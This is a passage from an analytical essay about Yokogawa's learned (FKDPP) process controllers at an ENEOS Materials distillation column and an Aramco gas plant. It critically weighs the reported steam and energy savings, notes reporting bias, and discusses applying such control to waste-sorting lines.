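The most widely quoted result is a 40% cut in steam compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this covers only the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level. The announcement does not give the column's total steam use, but if a quarter of it went to maintaining the level, for example, the saving for the whole column would be 10%.

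Manual control is also a fairly easy baseline to beat on this column. The operators changed the valves every quarter of an hour, and one employee said that a person could not operate both at once. Any automatic controller that adjusted both valves together every few seconds might have saved steam. A comparison with MPC would show how much of the 40% came from learning.

Plant staff said they had tried and failed to automate the valves with the plant's main control system and with advanced process control (APC). APC uses a predictive model to adjust ordinary control loops, much as MPC does. Their failure suggests that the column was difficult to control with conventional methods. But the staff did not describe the model they used, how long they worked on it or how much steam the column used, so it is hard to tell if a better MPC would have worked.

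ENEOS Materials chose the column because of this difficulty. Sakura said the company did not want to replace conventional controllers that already worked well. It looked for a process that needed frequent manual changes, had useful data and offered a worthwhile gain. That is a sensible way to choose a first project, but the saving is probably larger than a typical control loop would achieve.

The steam saving also differs from the throughput gain that a sorting plant wants. The published results show that the plant held quality steady while using less steam, but they do not show that the column processed more material.

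### A gas plant and a standard product

Yokogawa announced on 28 October 2025 that it and the oil company Aramco had commissioned several autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili, a major gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a Le Fil IA news summary that AI software wrote and published without prior human review, gives some early results. It describes several coordinated agents that run the plant's acid gas removal unit.

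Such a unit washes the gas with an amine solution, which absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. Steam then drives these gases out so the plant can reuse the solution. The operator can save energy by circulating less solution or using less steam, but going too far leaves too much acid gas in the product. The controller therefore operates under a constraint very close to a purity limit.

According to Le Fil IA, the first measurements, made before a detailed evaluation, showed that the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. The summary gives no figure for the acid gas left in the product, so it is unclear whether the plant ran closer to its limit or wasted less.

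Yokogawa has since moved from individual projects to a standard product. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), its CENTUM plant control system includes AI functions as standard from version R7.02, on sale since 19 November 2026. Two of these functions are AI Control and AI Estimation (Yokogawa, *Recent News*).

AI Control runs a policy trained with FKDPP on the controller that already handles the plant's ordinary loops. Operators monitor it from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. AI Estimation calculates a concentration or another quality measure from temperatures, pressures and flows, and shows how much each measurement contributed to the result.

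A running estimate of product quality would help where laboratory results arrive too late for control. It would add a source of error, though, because a biased estimate gives the wrong purity reserve, as a biased camera does.

Making the function standard removes much of the work of connecting a learned controller to the plant, but the controller still needs an accurate simulator, a suitable reward and a period of supervised operation. These took up most of the effort at Yokkaichi. The release also gives little indication of how many plants will use the function. More than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been delivered since 1975, according to Le Fil IA, but a plant can own the software without turning this function on.

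### From a column to a sorting line

None of these experiments and company reports involves a sorting plant where a learned controller sets the feed rate or belt speed subject to a purity limit. The *EnSort* project's planned test phase comes closest. The parcel and scrap-metal controllers decide how to move individual items, and the office robots correct people's mistakes. The two process plants handle liquids and gases.

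The Yokkaichi column's controller kept the liquid level, which is easy to measure, within a range that protected the product. A sorting line could control occupation density in the same way. The plant could find the densities at which purity stays above the limit and train a controller to stay within that range, using the belt sensor for quick feedback.

The method would work less well for waste because the right density depends on the mixture, as it did in the Leoben chip trials. The safe band would therefore have to change with the feed, and the plant would need to measure purity regularly to check the band.

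The simulator would also be harder to build for a sorting plant. The Yokkaichi engineers could start from design information and the well-understood physics of distillation. No comparable theory describes how crumpled packaging overlaps on a belt, so a sorting plant has to measure its own accuracy curve. Mistakes during trials are less serious on a sorting line, though, because it can store doubtful bales and send them through again. That costs much less than dealing with a serious upset in a column full of flammable liquid.

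### How much weight the company reports can bear

Yokogawa sells the controller, and it wrote or co-wrote most of the accounts of the Yokkaichi project. Control Global's article is based on a talk at Yokogawa's user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Sakura works for the customer and knows the plant firsthand, but his company also gains from a successful project, and the production team won an internal award for it. The claim that the 2022 trial was a world first came from Yokogawa's own survey.

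Yokogawa (2025) reports that an independent panel of engineers from operating and engineering companies gave FKDPP a Vaaler Award for innovation. The award shows that experienced engineers found the technology impressive, but it is no substitute for measuring how often the controller breaks a limit.

The most convincing evidence is that ENEOS Materials kept using the controller for four years. The company pays for the steam and for any bad batches, and its operators can return to conventional control whenever they want, so they probably would have done so if the controller had caused frequent trouble. Continued use doesn't prove that the controller is better than MPC, since a plant may reasonably keep one that works well enough.

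The reports also omit how often the fixed rules overruled the controller, which could be counted from its log. If this happened once a month, the good results came largely from the learned policy, but if it happened several times an hour, much of the benefit came from the rules, and another plant would have to copy them as carefully as the policy.

Companies also have less reason to announce a controller that engineers switched off after a month than one that saves 40% of the steam. Suppose 20 plants try learned control, five keep it and only those five publish. Every public report would then describe a success, although three quarters of the attempts failed. Readers cannot calculate the real success rate from such announcements, which omit the number of attempts.

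A fair comparison would alternate the learned controller with a well-tuned MPC on the same column, perhaps day by day, so that both face similar weather and feed. If steam use per tonne varies by about 10% from day to day, detecting a 5% difference between the controllers with 80% probability would take roughly 63 days with each, or about four months in total.

Comparing purity would take much longer, because failures are rare. Distinguishing a controller with 1% of samples off-specification from one with 2% would take about 2,300 independent samples from each, or about two years per controller at three laboratory samples a day. A plant that has sampled at this rate throughout four years of learned control already has enough data on the learned controller, and could publish its violation rate without a new experiment.
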